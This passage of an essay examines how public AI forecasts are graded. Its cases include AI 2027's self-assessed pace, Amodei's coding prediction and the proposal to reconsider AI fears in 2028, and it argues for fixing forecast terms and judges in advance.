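She points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely than others to expect striking progress. This selection effect is probably stronger in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records the "loudest" public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, and only one of the five had come true. That result is compatible with Todd's, because the people who make the loudest predictions can expect too much while most other people expect too little.

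The one success was a forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition with a fixed date and an established marking scheme. The failures included a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems "function more like employees", also in 2025, and its authors graded that passage fairly accurate. The two claims are similar but were judged differently, and there is no agreed test of whether a program has joined a workforce.

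Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. jessicata graded this false "in the relevant sense", apparently meaning code that big technology companies use rather than every line anyone generates. One reader first suggested that Amodei had meant lines of code, then checked the transcript and guessed that he had meant something like economically useful code. The reader still thought he was probably wrong. Amodei may instead have been talking only about Anthropic. A supporter and a critic could each choose the interpretation that suited them.

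### *AI 2027* against the calendar

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate programming and then become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vaguer statements are more likely to come true. He and his colleagues gave details anyway because a specific story is more useful.

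In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At 50%, a development that the scenario puts a year away would take two years.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
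| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Self-grading is an obvious weakness, but these graders did not always choose the more flattering option. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gave 75%. They preferred to average by category, which gave the lower figure, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power and they thought a simple average gave that topic too much weight.

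Choosing which graph to judge the forecast against was harder, because one published with the scenario contained an error. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete grew at 66% of the pace predicted in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version. A strict judge would use the graph that readers saw in 2025, since people may correct a forecast only before they know the result. The corrected version is a better test of the reasoning behind the scenario.

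The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research got a low grade partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. After a later experiment, they decided that AI had been helping programmers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. AI Futures Project members explained that their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year.

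In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the graders had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped old ones, including the software benchmark forecast, which had gone badly, and the computing power forecasts, most of which had gone well. They also acknowledged that the scenario was clearly wrong in predicting that China would merge its AI projects. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, a subject on which the worried forecasters in the 2025 survey had expected too much.

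Some outside graders have been kinder and others harsher. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, calls the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and puts progress only about a month behind schedule. Two assessments from November 2026 appeared to contradict each other. One of them, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to the post, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, several months ahead of the scenario. Anthropic removed some key findings before publication, so outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

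In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI in their own work. He found that AI could reliably complete only much shorter tasks than the scenario and the usual benchmarks suggested, and that the gap was growing. Both assessments could be right, because a company's research may speed up even if its AI still fails at long, messy tasks. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore both feel vindicated by the same month's news.

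### The same error from opposite wishes

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but its authors regard superintelligence as dangerous. In a 2025 discussion, one of them said that he had honestly expected superintelligence that soon, and that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his expected dates move later again. If he wanted more time, his error was in the opposite direction from his wish. He might also have wanted to be proved right, or to alarm people into acting, and the error would fit those wishes better.

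People's hopes about how a forecast is graded can differ from their hopes about its outcome. A forecaster who dreads superintelligence may hope that his scenario fails, yet still want a generous grade because it carries his name. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "He got it all right", then lists three mistakes. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he benefits if readers trust Kokotajlo. The mistakes he lists include both underestimates and overestimates. AI mastered the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast, while the rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

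Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, said that AI would probably become smarter than any single human in 2025. The policy researcher Miles Brundage thought that AI capable of causing a disaster would probably arrive the same year, and introduced his answer with "unfortunately". Both overestimated AI progress, although Musk presumably wanted that progress and Brundage did not. Their errors alone do not show which of them wanted the outcome he forecast.

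Some forecasting errors have known causes that have little to do with hope. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes an analysis of a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She had assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Her figure came mainly from one paper about an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains.

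Even so, Cotra had rounded the figure down for various reasons when other people might have rounded it up. A wish for a particular outcome could influence a choice like that, but so could ordinary caution. To tell which it was, a researcher would need many such choices by people whose wishes were on record before the results came in. None of the gradings included a record of anyone's wishes.

### Passed benchmarks and late arrivals

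The outcome of a forecasting question answers only that question. By the end of 2025, AI had scored above the human baseline on RE-Bench, whose tasks come from machine-learning research. An enthusiast and a worried person might both conclude that AI could now do that research. Epoch AI warns against this conclusion because the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves many parallel jobs and millions of lines of code.

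Loose wording can also allow a forecast to be counted as correct on the strength of a narrow result. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that grades its own predictions, had forecast that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard". In July 2026 a Chinese model ranked first on a leaderboard for building websites, and the review counted the forecast as correct. Its graders noted that this was not an overall lead. Many readers had probably hoped for or feared an overall lead.

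Some forecasts have no agreed measure. *AI 2027* could grade its revenue forecast to the nearest billion dollars, but another reader of its grading objected that nobody can grade the claim that a model is safe until something goes badly wrong.

When a forecast's date passes without the event, a believer can call the forecast late rather than wrong. Musk made his forecast for 2025 in 2024. In 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, would come the next year "for sure". His wording had changed, so it is harder to say whether this was the old forecast with a new date.

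The pace calculation for *AI 2027* also tends to make errors look like delays. If AI progressed at a fifth of the scenario's speed, the calculation would give 20%, and superintelligence would still seem to be coming. The graders say they first check whether events are "roughly on track" or heading somewhere else entirely, but they have not said how large a departure would make them abandon the scenario. They have at least revised their dates in both directions. They moved them later during 2025, and then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

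A warning can also prevent the event it describes. If *AI 2027* persuades governments to slow development, its forecast of superintelligence may turn out wrong because people believed it. But a forecaster who was simply wrong could also use this as an excuse.

### A date for thinking again

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, asks people who fear AI to pause in January 2028 if the situation then feels "basically like it does today", and to consider whether their focus on doom comes from the evidence or from emotional distress. The post argues that frightened people can confirm one another's fears indefinitely, always believing that disaster is close. It describes this explanation as speculative and notes that "basically like it does today" is hard to define.

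One reader objected that the date was badly chosen, because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought advanced AI would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037. His rough impression was that a quiet start to 2028 would not contradict perhaps 80% of registered predictions. His objection matters even though the percentage is imprecise. The table compares two invented forecasters before and after such a start.

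| | Before 2028 | 2028 to 2037 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer forecast, made in 2025 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| The same, if AI has not arrived by 2028 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Shorter forecast, made in 2025 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| The same, if AI has not arrived by 2028 | 0% | 67% | 33% |

If advanced AI has not arrived by the start of 2028, the forecaster with the longer timeline should lower the chance of it arriving by the end of 2037 from 80% to 75%, and has little reason to relax. The other forecaster has to lower it from 90% to 67%. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now think there is about a 73% chance that the first has the better forecast. The absence of advanced AI by then would therefore be good evidence against the most alarming dates, but weak evidence against concern in general.

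Another reader pointed out that a delay would reveal little about how dangerous advanced AI will be when it arrives. The proposal still has some force, because people frightened by the most widely shared scenarios would have reason to reconsider, whatever specialists had privately expected. Its supporters also fairly asked what the specialists would accept before the 2030s as evidence against their view. One answer was that companies might decline to build the next generation of enormous computing centres because newer models were disappointing. Slower progress in algorithms despite widespread use of AI for programming would also be encouraging.

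### Fixing the terms in advance

Forecasters have to settle the wording before they know the result. Amodei's prediction would have been much easier to grade if it had read "By 30 September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines of code added to products at these ten companies". That might be a poor measure of how useful AI is, but people could have discussed its weaknesses before they knew which side those weaknesses favoured. A sceptic wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* after picturing himself gloating at Christmas 2027 and realising that this would not count unless he published his predictions first. One of them, that "nothing particularly scary happens", is similarly hard to grade because people can easily disagree about what is scary.

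A forecast with a date needs a rule for near misses. Armstrong and colleagues allowed Kurzweil two extra years, which is reasonable for a forecast made ten years ahead but far too long for one made six months ahead. Forecasters who think a slightly late outcome should count as correct can say so when they make the forecast.

The judge should not be the forecaster, someone the forecaster pays or a company that can remove the question. Two judges who hope for opposite outcomes would be better than one, if they agree on which sources to use and who settles disagreements. If no outsider will do the work, the judge can at least publish the grading rules. *Situational awareness a two-year scorecard*, which grades predictions by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists what would change its grades.

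Forecasters also need to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds, and by how much. Participants in the adversarial collaboration did this for AI, and the woman on dialysis can do it for laboratory-grown kidneys. Suppose she gives them a 30% chance of reaching hospitals by the end of 2036. She decides to raise this to 60% if a trial in people begins by the end of 2031, and lower it to 10% if none does. These figures are consistent only if she gives the trial a 40% chance, because 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If she thinks the trial is 80% likely, her 60% and 10% figures imply a 50% chance for the kidneys, not 30%, and she has to change at least one of her estimates.
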